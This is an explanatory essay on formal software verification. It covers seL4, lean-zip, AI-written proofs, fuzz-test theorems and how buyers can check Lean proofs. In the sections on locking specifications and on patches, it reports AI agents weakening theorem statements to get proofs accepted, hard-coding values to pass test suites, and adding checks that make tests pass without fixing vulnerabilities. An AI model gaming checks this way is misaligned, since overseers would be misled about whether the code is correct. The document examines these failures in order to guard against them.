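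The easiest way to connect a model to a program is to run both on the same random inputs, as Cedar's developers do every night. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had an AI copy functions from CPython, the standard implementation of Python, into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before the AI tried to prove anything about it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed these tests and a review by a second AI agent, and the work had produced 418 bug reports about Python.

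If the model and the program differ on a fraction p of the generated inputs, N independent tests all miss the difference with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With 30,000 tests, a difference that affects one input in 10,000 goes undetected about 5% of the time, and one that affects a single value of a 32-bit number goes undetected more than 99.999% of the time. The fraction p depends on how the inputs are chosen. Tests on uniformly random 32-bit numbers would expose the faulty model of `deposit` almost at once, since about half of all pairs overflow, but tests with realistic bank balances might never expose it.

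### seL4

The seL4 microkernel shows what it takes to connect a proof fully to the program that runs. An operating system's kernel, unlike a proof assistant's, is the part that runs with complete control of the hardware, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell but chose not to ship it, because Haskell programs need a runtime system that is much bigger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify.

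The team described the kernel in Isabelle at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides which thread (a running task) gets the processor next, shows the differences:

| Layer | Lines in Isabelle | How it describes the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | searches queues of threads in order of priority |
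| C implementation | 15,000, translated from 8,700 lines of C | does the same search with pointers and packed bits |

The proof shows that each layer *refines* the one above it, meaning that it does only what the upper layer allows. Let R be a relation that connects a state σ of the upper layer with a matching state s of the lower one. For every possible step of the lower layer, the team had to prove that

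if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′) for some σ′.

If the C code switches to the ready thread with the highest priority, the abstract specification has a matching step, because it allows a switch to any ready thread. If the C code could switch to a thread that isn't ready, that step would have no match and the proof would fail. Since every step of the C code has a match, it follows by induction that every run of the kernel matches a run the specification allows.

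Refinement gives the lower layer only the guarantees that the upper layer already has. The 2009 abstract specification allowed a kernel that always chose the idle thread and never ran a program. The executable specification rules this out by fixing the order of the search. The team later made the abstract specification deterministic as well, because the proof that programs can't read each other's secrets required it.

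Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects can use. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took eight person-years and 110,000 lines of proof, while the step down to C took less than three person-years and 55,000 lines. Most of the effort in the first step went into *invariants*, facts that every kernel operation must preserve, for example that the links in a list point to the right places. The whole proof is 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated proofs, or about 23 lines for each line of C. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost at $362 per line of code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

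Student projects and work on another version of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. For example, the interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code tested for zero.

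The original proof stopped at the C code. With about two more person-years of work, the researchers built a tool that proves that a particular compiled binary matches the meaning of the C code. This proof has to be rerun after each compilation, unlike CompCert's, but it works with GCC, an ordinary compiler. The researchers found no compiler bugs with the tool, but did find small differences between their formal version of C and the compiler's. The tool relies on automatic solvers that lack a small kernel like Isabelle's. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, it covers 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

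seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

- About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, as is a similar amount for other processors.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works to specification and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
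- The team found all the conditions under which the kernel's own view of memory is reliable. Isabelle did not force it to be complete here.
- For the proof about secrets only, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The foundation says outright that this is false, since the model leaves out timing.

The foundation also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but it considers the assumptions listed above much more likely to cause trouble. I think the record supports this view. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that release 17.0.0, in 2026, fixed security-relevant faults in configurations without a proof and in code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported some of these faults. A buyer therefore has to check whether the proofs cover their version. Heiser notes, for instance, that the proofs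 apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) describes a search for faults of this kind in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all. The researchers reviewed and tested the three systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

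None of the bugs was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, this layer encoded requests in a way that let a client insert extra commands. Three bugs were in specifications. The other two were in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the underlying prover had crashed.

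The researchers then built a testing toolkit for these boundaries, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes don't show how reliable verified software is in general. But the study gives testers good reason to start with the parts of a system that the proof doesn't cover, and to test the tools that report whether the proof succeeded.

### What a verified compression library assumes

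The main theorem of lean-zip, the Lean version of the compression library zlib, is that decompressing the output of `compress` returns the original data. An early version of the theorem covered data of less than a gigabyte, while the one in Lean's June slides lets the caller set the limit. The theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so further theorems or tests are needed to show that the compressed files are smaller or that other programs can open them.

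*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from 2026, describes an attempt to break the library. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on altered files. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. The code that reads ZIP archives had no proofs and used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may then write far past the end of the reserved space.

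Suppose a backup program uses lean-zip to compress files and later restore them. The theorem guarantees that users get their files back only if all of the following hold:

| Assumption | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| The data is within the theorem's size limit | check the size before calling `compress` |
| The compressed file has not changed on disk | store a checksum and a second copy |
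| The code that reads and writes the files is correct | test this code hardest, since it has no proof |
| Lean's compiler and the C compiler preserve the program's meaning | compare the compiled program with the original zlib on many files |
| Lean's runtime is correct | install the fix for the bug above and watch for others |
| The computer has enough memory | try the largest permitted file on the smallest supported machine |
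| The operating system and hardware don't corrupt the program's data | use memory that corrects errors, and restore some files as a test |
| The installed program comes from the source code in the theorem | rebuild it from that source and compare the files |
| Lean's axioms are consistent and its kernel is sound | list the axioms and run an independent checker |

The list depends on the use as well as the code. A website that unpacks files from strangers can't assume that `compress` produced them, so this theorem doesn't cover malicious uploads. Its developers would need a different theorem, which says that for any input the decompressor either reports an error or returns data within the size limit.

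## Having AI write the code and the proof

Until recently, few developers could afford proofs like these. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proving a typical program correct would cost more than its bugs are likely to. According to 2009 figures, each line of C in seL4 required half a person-day of proof work, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to do such work. Developers also have less reason to pay for a proof because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

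Suppose a developer expects to lose B through bugs that a proof would prevent. If the specification costs S and the proof costs P, verification pays when

S + P < B.

AI reduces P, the cost of the proof. If P falls close to zero, verification is worthwhile whenever the specification costs less than the bugs it would prevent, which is true of much more software. AI also writes a growing share of programs, so a proof can replace some of the code review that people no longer have time to do.

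### Specify, generate, check

People first write the specification, perhaps with an AI's help, then test it and fix its wording. AI agents then write the program and the proof, and the kernel checks the result. If the check fails, the agents receive the error messages and the goals still to prove, and try again. Kleppmann considers this one of the best uses of language models, because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense when the kernel rejects invalid proofs and a failed attempt only wastes time.

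For sorting, people would supply the earlier definition of `Sorts` and this outline:

```
def aiSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry

theorem aiSort_correct : Sorts aiSort := sorry
```

`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing program or proof. Lean accepts an outline with `sorry` in place of both, but gives a warning. The AI agent then has to replace the placeholders with an actual program and proof.

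Suppose the agent writes an insertion sort with this version of `put`, the function that inserts one number into a sorted list:

```
def put (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys =>
    if x < y then x :: y :: ys
    else if x = y then y :: ys
    else y :: put x ys
```

The line with `x = y` drops a number that is already in the list, which would be right for a set but is wrong here. To prove that `aiSort` returns a reordering of its input, the agent tries to prove that `put x l` is a reordering of `x :: l`. In the case where x equals y, it still has to prove

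```
List.Perm (y :: ys) (x :: y :: ys)
```

This is impossible, because the second list is longer. With the correct version of `put`, a different case leads to

```
List.Perm (y :: x :: ys) (x :: y :: ys)
```

This goal is true, but an agent that doesn't find the library's lemma about swapping two elements may get stuck on it too. An unfinished proof can therefore mean either that the program has a bug or that the prover is too weak, and the two goals look much alike.

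When a proof attempt fails, the quickest way to find out whether the program or the prover is at fault is to run the program. On [2, 2] the faulty `aiSort` returns [2], so the theorem is false and no prover can prove it. If thousands of small inputs give no counterexample, the prover is the more likely problem, and a hint, more time or a stronger model may help. The test has to use the whole program, because an intermediate goal can be false even when the program is correct. For example, the agent may try to prove that `put` always returns a list in order. This fails for `put 2 [3, 1]`, but `aiSort` never passes `put` an unordered list, so the agent only needs to add the condition that the input list is in order to the lemma.

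Sometimes no program can meet the specification, for example if it requires a transitive ordering of rock, paper and scissors by which beats which. Every program the agent writes will then have a counterexample, and people have to change the specification.

A failed proof can be useful just for the bugs it reveals. Tolmach and Klaus recount how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked the model Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of another Anthropic product. With a couple of short prompts, it proposed 16 changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations). Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but point out that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct, because the AI wrote the model of the code and the specification as well as the proofs.

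### Locking the specification

An agent with the faulty `put` can make the proof succeed in two ways. It can delete the line that drops duplicates, or it can keep the program and change the theorem:

```
theorem aiSort_correct (xs : List Nat) (h : xs.Nodup) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (aiSort xs) ∧
    List.Perm (aiSort xs) xs
```

`Nodup` means the list has no duplicates, so the faulty line does no harm and the kernel will accept a proof. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

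The one-gigabyte limit in the early lean-zip theorem is a mild example. De Moura explains in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the AI's proof needed a bound on the number of steps, and the AI chose one large enough for the proof to succeed. He thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. Readers of the theorem can easily see the limit, so it doesn't mislead them, but if the specification had been fixed in advance, the AI would have had to ask before adding it.

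The lock has to cover the text of the theorem, every definition the theorem uses, and the list of permitted axioms. If it covered only the text of the theorem, an agent could remove the reordering clause from the definition of `Sorts`, and the line `theorem aiSort_correct : Sorts aiSort` would look the same as before. A simple method is to give the agent read-only access to the files that contain the theorem, definitions and axiom list, and to run the final check on a separate copy that the agent can't reach.

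De Moura argues that the verifier should be open source and outside any single vendor's control, because a vendor that supplies both the AI and the verifier has a conflict of interest.

An agent may correctly conclude that a specification is wrong. It should then report the counterexample and propose a change for a person to accept or reject. If people never allow changes, they will end up with a program that meets the wrong specification or no program at all.

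De Moura also claims that "a proof cannot be gamed", unlike a set of tests. His example is a C compiler of 100,000 lines that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux, but according to de Moura it also contains hard-coded values just to pass the test suite. Such values would not be enough to prove a theorem about all inputs. However, an agent can still exploit a weak specification without editing it, for example by returning the empty list when the specification only requires the output to be in order.

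### How much people still do

zkSecurity, a security research group, describes a small project that follows this procedure. One of its researchers has Claude Code write programs directly in RISC-V assembly language and prove them correct in Lean, with no C or Rust. The programs run on a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. Bugs are hard to diagnose there, since outsiders see little more than encoded values that look like random numbers. The method comes from a 2013 paper on writing assembly code inside a proof assistant. The researcher read it about ten years ago and wanted to try it, but was put off by the labour of writing the proofs by hand.

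People did more of the work in earlier projects. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself, but needed the author as a "project manager" for the whole formalisation. Computer scientist Ilya Sergey divided the work similarly when he verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts, in 39,000 lines of Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), Claude repaired broken proofs, repeated established patterns and handled routine cases, but a person still had to come up with new proof strategies. Sergey's project used Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which several newer models have since replaced.

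Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a rough idea of how much human work agents can save. In July 2025 the company spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof about a set of payment rules, because agents weren't yet good enough to help much. Its engineers now wouldn't be surprised if agents did more than 95% of the same proof.

The largest measured saving comes from a task that required people to write very little specification. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook, *Logical Foundations*, into Lean. People spent about two days on the project, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, which makes it about 350 times faster. A translation is correct if it means the same as the original, so the team could define correctness once and have a program generate the specification for each statement. The amount of human checking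 stays the same however many statements there are. A new program with its own purpose needs its own specification, so the saving will be smaller.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published a much larger project, which also avoided writing a new specification for each program. They used *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of altered or random inputs to see if any of them makes it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on open-source libraries. A typical one is a short C function:

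```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzing tool calls this function repeatedly with different data. The function only gives the tool an *entry point*, which is a way to start the code, and doesn't specify what `parse_document` should return. The test fails if the program crashes.

The same function can serve as a specification if "for each input the tool tried" becomes "for every input". In outline, the theorem is

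for every input d smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program run on d exits normally.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026, in Russian) reports that a program converted the existing tests into formal specifications and Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. This also locks the specification fairly well, because the entry points existed before the proof and served another purpose.

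A proof of this kind has to show, among other things, that the program never reads or writes outside the memory it owns. Suppose a file begins with a number n, and the program copies the next n bytes into a space of 100 bytes. Unless the program ensures that n ≤ 100, the proof can't be completed, because a file with n = 200 would make the program write past the end of the space. Fuzzing can miss such a bug if the program reaches the faulty line only after the file has passed several other checks.

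Anthropic reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including CVE-2026-56132, a vulnerability in the XML parser libexpat. If such a bug could crash a tested entry point, the theorem can hold only for the repaired program, so people still running the old version don't have the guarantee.

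#### What "verified" means here

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The guarantee covers 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, for inputs under 64 MB, and holds in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

A "verified" library can therefore still give wrong answers. An XML reader that reported every document as empty would meet this specification. The proof also doesn't cover functions that no proved entry point calls.

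Assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false, can strengthen the guarantee. If a fuzz test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output equals the original, then proving that the assertion never fails also proves that compression loses no data. How much correct behaviour a theorem guarantees therefore depends on what the fuzz test's author chose to assert.

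The 64 MB limit is reasonable for many uses, and an application can enforce it by rejecting larger files. But it leaves out bugs that appear only in files of more than four billion bytes, whose length doesn't fit in a 32-bit number.

The processor is a more serious restriction. Leip notes that x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. Someone with an x86 laptop runs a different compiled file from the one the theorem covers. Most bugs in the C source would show up in both files, so the RISC-V proof is good evidence about the source, but it can't rule out a fault that the compiler introduces only on x86. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover problems caused by concurrent threads, libraries loaded at run time or faulty hardware.

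#### The size of the proofs

OpenNET and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) put the total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. The lower total is much more plausible, because OpenNET also gives about 600,000 lines for a compiled program with 18,000 instructions. At that length, 239 entry points would need about 143 million lines, while a total of a billion would mean more than four million lines per entry point.

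The same figures give about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. The seL4 proof had about 23 lines per line of C, and one line of C usually compiles to several instructions. So the AI's proofs are several times longer for the same amount of source code, although they prove much less about it.

#### Beyond crashes

The project also included two proofs about what a program computes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, but it was possible because a precise standard already existed.

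In another project, AI generated a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of CPython's semantics. The developers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 programs that behaved differently. OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases. Differences were possible because the proof is about the formal description, not CPython itself. The tests measure how closely the two match.

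### Requirements that people can formalise now

*Freedom from crashes and memory errors* is the easiest requirement to formalise, because nearly every program needs it in nearly the same wording. Runtime Verification proved it for part of Binder, the component Android programs use to send each other messages. For any bytes a program sends, the decoding code returns either a valid object or an error code, and never stops with a run-time failure. The proof contains no `sorry` and depends on one added axiom, about the sizes of data types.

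*Protocol rules* are also good candidates, since the people who design a protocol already have to agree on its rules. Category Labs verified rules for a blockchain (a shared ledger of transactions) that accepts each transaction before executing it. Between those steps, the sender could spend the money set aside for the fee. Accounts therefore keep a reserve, but an account may spend from it if it has not delegated its authority and has not recently asked to change its delegation status. The company proved that the sender of every accepted transaction can still pay at least the fee when the transaction executes. The requirement fits in one sentence, but it would be hard to check by hand that no sequence of transactions can abuse the exception.

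Proving *equivalence to older code* needs hardly any new specification, because the old program serves as one. This suits the many companies using AI to rewrite working software. De Moura mentions 40 million lines of COBOL that Amazon's cloud division modernised for Toyota, and Microsoft's translation of its cryptographic library is another case. Lean's slides quote Son Ho, who works on that project: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." As with any reference program, the old program's bugs become requirements unless people list them as exceptions.

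Proving equivalence would be particularly useful for security fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities, varying the instructions and the way the models worked. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the vulnerability and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. Few repairs succeeded. Some fixed only part of the vulnerability, others added checks that made the tests pass without removing the cause, and others changed what the application did.

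A theorem that the repaired program never crashes couldn't be proved if the repair left a way to crash it, but it could be proved if the repair made the program reject every file. A second theorem could rule out that kind of repair by requiring the repaired program to give the same result as the old one on every input that the old one handled safely. Deciding which inputs those are takes some care, because a memory error doesn't always cause a visible crash.

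Some requirements can be formalised only with a more detailed model of the program. De Moura's example is a cryptographic program whose running time must not depend on the secret key, since an attacker could otherwise learn the key by timing the program. Stating this precisely requires a model that describes timing or memory access, which an ordinary model of inputs and outputs leaves out.

### Requirements that resist it

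Many rules are hard to formalise because nobody has written them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's implicit rules. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for. If a shop's website lets a customer use the same voucher twice, the program doesn't crash or corrupt memory. "Each voucher is valid once" would be easy to write in Lean, but somebody has to think of it first. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to look for such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A search like this could also help people write specifications, because each bug it finds points to a rule that the specification should contain.

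Other requirements can't be stated exactly, even after someone has thought of them. Keles compares software to a car. The engine, like a database, has a simple, well-defined task. The seat, like a user interface, has to suit people's bodies and tastes, for which there are guidelines but no formula. One can prove that a button always stays on the screen, but not that the screen is easy to use. Keles concludes that the closer a layer of software is to its users, the harder it is to say what would make it correct.

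People may also disagree about what the software should do. De Moura notes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements. Writing the specification formally lets others see and dispute these judgements, which would otherwise be hidden in the code, but it doesn't settle them.

### Will verified software become normal?

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He expected proofs to become much cheaper, AI-written code to need them, and their precision to compensate for the unreliability of language models. He imagined that developers would eventually ignore the AI's code, as most now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. The remaining difficulties would be writing the right specification and persuading people that the methods had become practical.

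Interest in formal verification has grown. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points to a sharp rise in searches for the subject over two years and gives much the same reasons as Kleppmann. He adds a commercial reason, that once AI makes programming very fast, any further gains have to come from making sure the programs are correct. Keles, who has long argued for testing alongside proof, wrote in November 2026 that AI had made verification mainstream. That seems right about what developers discuss and try, but most software in use still has no proof.

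De Moura wants to go further and rebuild the software that everything else depends on, with proofs from the start. He would begin with cryptography, compression, databases, programs that read common file formats, and compilers. His main argument is that if two components are each proved correct against a shared specification, the combination is correct as well, whereas testing them separately reveals little about whether they will work together. The benefit grows with the size of the system. He also expects verification to save time, because proofs could shorten the years that some industries spend on testing and certification.

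The argument about components holds when the components on both sides of a boundary have proofs. As long as only some components do, the boundaries remain a weak point. In the three distributed systems, for example, most of the bugs were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and disk. De Moura accepts that a large gap remains between zlib, which has a clear standard and does one thing at a time, and a database or a distributed system.

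Keles's objection concerns what people may conclude when they hear that software is "formally verified". A bug report is easy to check because it only has to show one bad input, which anyone can run to see the failure. A proof of correctness covers every input, and a mistake in the definitions, the model or the prover can undermine all of it. So a person who can't judge those parts has less reason to believe the proof than the bug report, even though the kernel has checked every step.

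Keles thinks the label "formally verified" used to be more informative. When researchers announced a verified compiler or microkernel, their reputations depended on having proved something substantial. Other experts reviewed the work and built on it, and even then people found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine. An example in de Moura's own essay supports this worry. While verifying Rabia, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a decision, Sergey's group found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two separate tools had missed.

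None of this is a reason not to write proofs, and Keles is "very optimistic" about them. He and de Moura would start in much the same place, since everything on de Moura's list is closer to the engine than to the seat. They differ more over Kleppmann's hope that developers could stop looking at the code. That would be reasonable for a sorting function, whose specification covers everything its users need, but a mistake for the XML library. Its theorem rules out crashes but not wrong answers, so people still have to test or review what the library returns.

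Keles proposes that developers stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved and what users have to trust. This would take little effort and prevent many misunderstandings. The October project's claim would be that 239 entry points exit normally on inputs under 64 MB, in a model of RISC-V and Linux.

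## Checking a proof that someone else delivers

A buyer who receives a program with a Lean proof can check what the proof establishes without reading it. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions for this purpose on the Xena blog:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

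How much care the last three need depends on who supplies the proof. Lean's developers call a proof *honest* if its author is trying to produce a valid one, even if they make mistakes, and *malicious* if its code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. They count unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A trick that an AI stumbles on while trying to get a proof accepted does the same damage as a deliberate one.

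### Read the statement

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement is the faulty two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem mentioned earlier. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
import Mathlib

def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

`Mathlib` is Lean's library of mathematics, and `ℕ` is another way to write `Nat`, which includes zero. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, and a short proof shows that this version is false:

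```
example : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 3 (by norm_num) 0 0 0 (by norm_num)
```

The proof applies the supposed theorem to n = 3 and a = b = c = 0, where both sides are 0. A single zero causes the same problem, since 0³ + 5³ = 5³. Adding the conditions `a > 0` and `b > 0` repairs the statement. No condition on `c` is needed, because the left side is then positive and `c` can't be zero.

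Nobody can validly prove a false statement, but a mistake in a definition can make a theorem true for the wrong reason. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, describes a faulty version of the Hodge conjecture, which is about shapes given by polynomial equations. The definition of these shapes contained two conditions that only a shape with no points can meet, so the formal conjecture was vacuously true. Buzzard proved this in Lean, and the maintainers have marked the conjecture as incomplete.

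To review a statement, the reader starts at the main theorem and opens each definition it uses, then the definitions those use, stopping at a library they trust. Buzzard stops at Mathlib because human experts have checked it. The reader can skip the proofs, since they don't affect what the statement means. The other three questions can settle whether the statement has a proof, but their answers matter to the buyer only if the statement is faithful.

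### When the statement is thousands of lines long

A Lean expert can usually read the statement quickly, unless the library lacks the necessary definitions. A newer formalisation of the Hodge conjecture, proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, uses more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups is another case. A group describes the symmetries of an object, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic groups*. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents directed by the company's staff wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days to formalize it. The formal statement has to define every family and every sporadic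 group, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups.

The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files. Buzzard puts the essential definitions at around 5,600 lines. A careful reader who manages 50 lines an hour would need 112 hours to read them, or almost three working weeks. At the same speed, the Hodge conjecture would take five working weeks.

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that is too broad would not make the theorem false. At the extreme, an entry that covered every finite simple group would make it trivial. Reviewers of such a list should therefore look hardest for entries that are too broad. The Hodge formalisation is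 a statement without a proof, so it has no such evidence for its definitions.

Further theorems can test the definitions too. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and how many elements it has. A proof that Axiom's versions of these groups have the same structure as Höhn's would give readers much less reason to doubt those 15 definitions.

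### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased AI model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

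Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Buzzard's count in November. For about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalisations were complete.

One of these papers presents a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Formalizing that corollary is an achievement, but a reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would think the kernel had checked the whole conjecture.

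The most prominent number theory result in the release is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This result is much easier to check. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the Lean code made the other papers more reliable, because more than half of all the papers had none and a sign error led to all three withdrawals. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without Lean code "could have issues". For many of the papers with code, nobody had worked through all four questions by mid-November, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

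### Build the code in isolation

Compiling a Lean project runs its tactics, which are programs that can do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files. Buzzard therefore compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a *sandbox*, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. He made no claim about the proof until he had seen it compile.

A failed build doesn't always mean that the proof is wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the AI agents that write the site applied Buzzard's questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the current release because Lean had changed since the agents wrote them. The agents repaired both without changing a statement. A supplier can avoid this problem by naming the exact Lean release to use.

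A successful build of an honest project shows that the kernel has accepted the proofs, but they may still have gaps. A `sorry` produces only a warning, which is easy to miss in a long build log. Lean's editor also shows a double blue check mark beside each proved theorem, even if the theorem relies on a lemma elsewhere whose own proof is `sorry`.

### List the axioms

To find such gaps, the buyer asks Lean which axioms the theorem depends on. For the unfinished sorting outline in the previous section, the command and its answer are

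```
#print axioms aiSort_correct
-- 'aiSort_correct' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean turns each `sorry` into a use of `sorryAx`, an axiom that proves anything. The command follows every lemma that the proof uses, so it finds a `sorry` at any depth. A finished proof should list only some or all of Lean's three standard axioms:

| Axiom | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `propext` | two propositions that imply each other are equal |
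| `Quot.sound` | if a type is defined by treating certain values as the same, as fractions treat 1/2 and 2/4, those values are equal in it |
| `Classical.choice` | one can pick a member of any type that has one, without a method for finding it |

If any other axiom appears, the proof depends on that axiom being true. Some added axioms are reasonable, such as the one about data type sizes in the Android Binder proof, but the buyer has to read each one.

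The list of axioms can change without any tampering. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two standard axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists all three. The file was the same, but the newer release used a different library lemma to complete the proof.

#### Proofs that run compiled code

An axiom with `_native` in its name means that the proof relies on *native evaluation*. Some proofs need a long calculation, which is slow in the kernel. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and adds an axiom stating that the result is correct. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the trusted base includes Lean's compiler.

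It also includes any instruction to replace one function with another when the program runs. Programmers use these instructions to substitute a faster version, and Lean doesn't check that the two agree:

```
def fast : Bool := true

@[implemented_by fast]
def slow : Bool := false

theorem oops : slow = true := by native_decide
```

`slow` is false by definition, but the compiled program runs `fast` instead and gets true. Lean therefore accepts a theorem that amounts to "false = true", from which anything can be proved.

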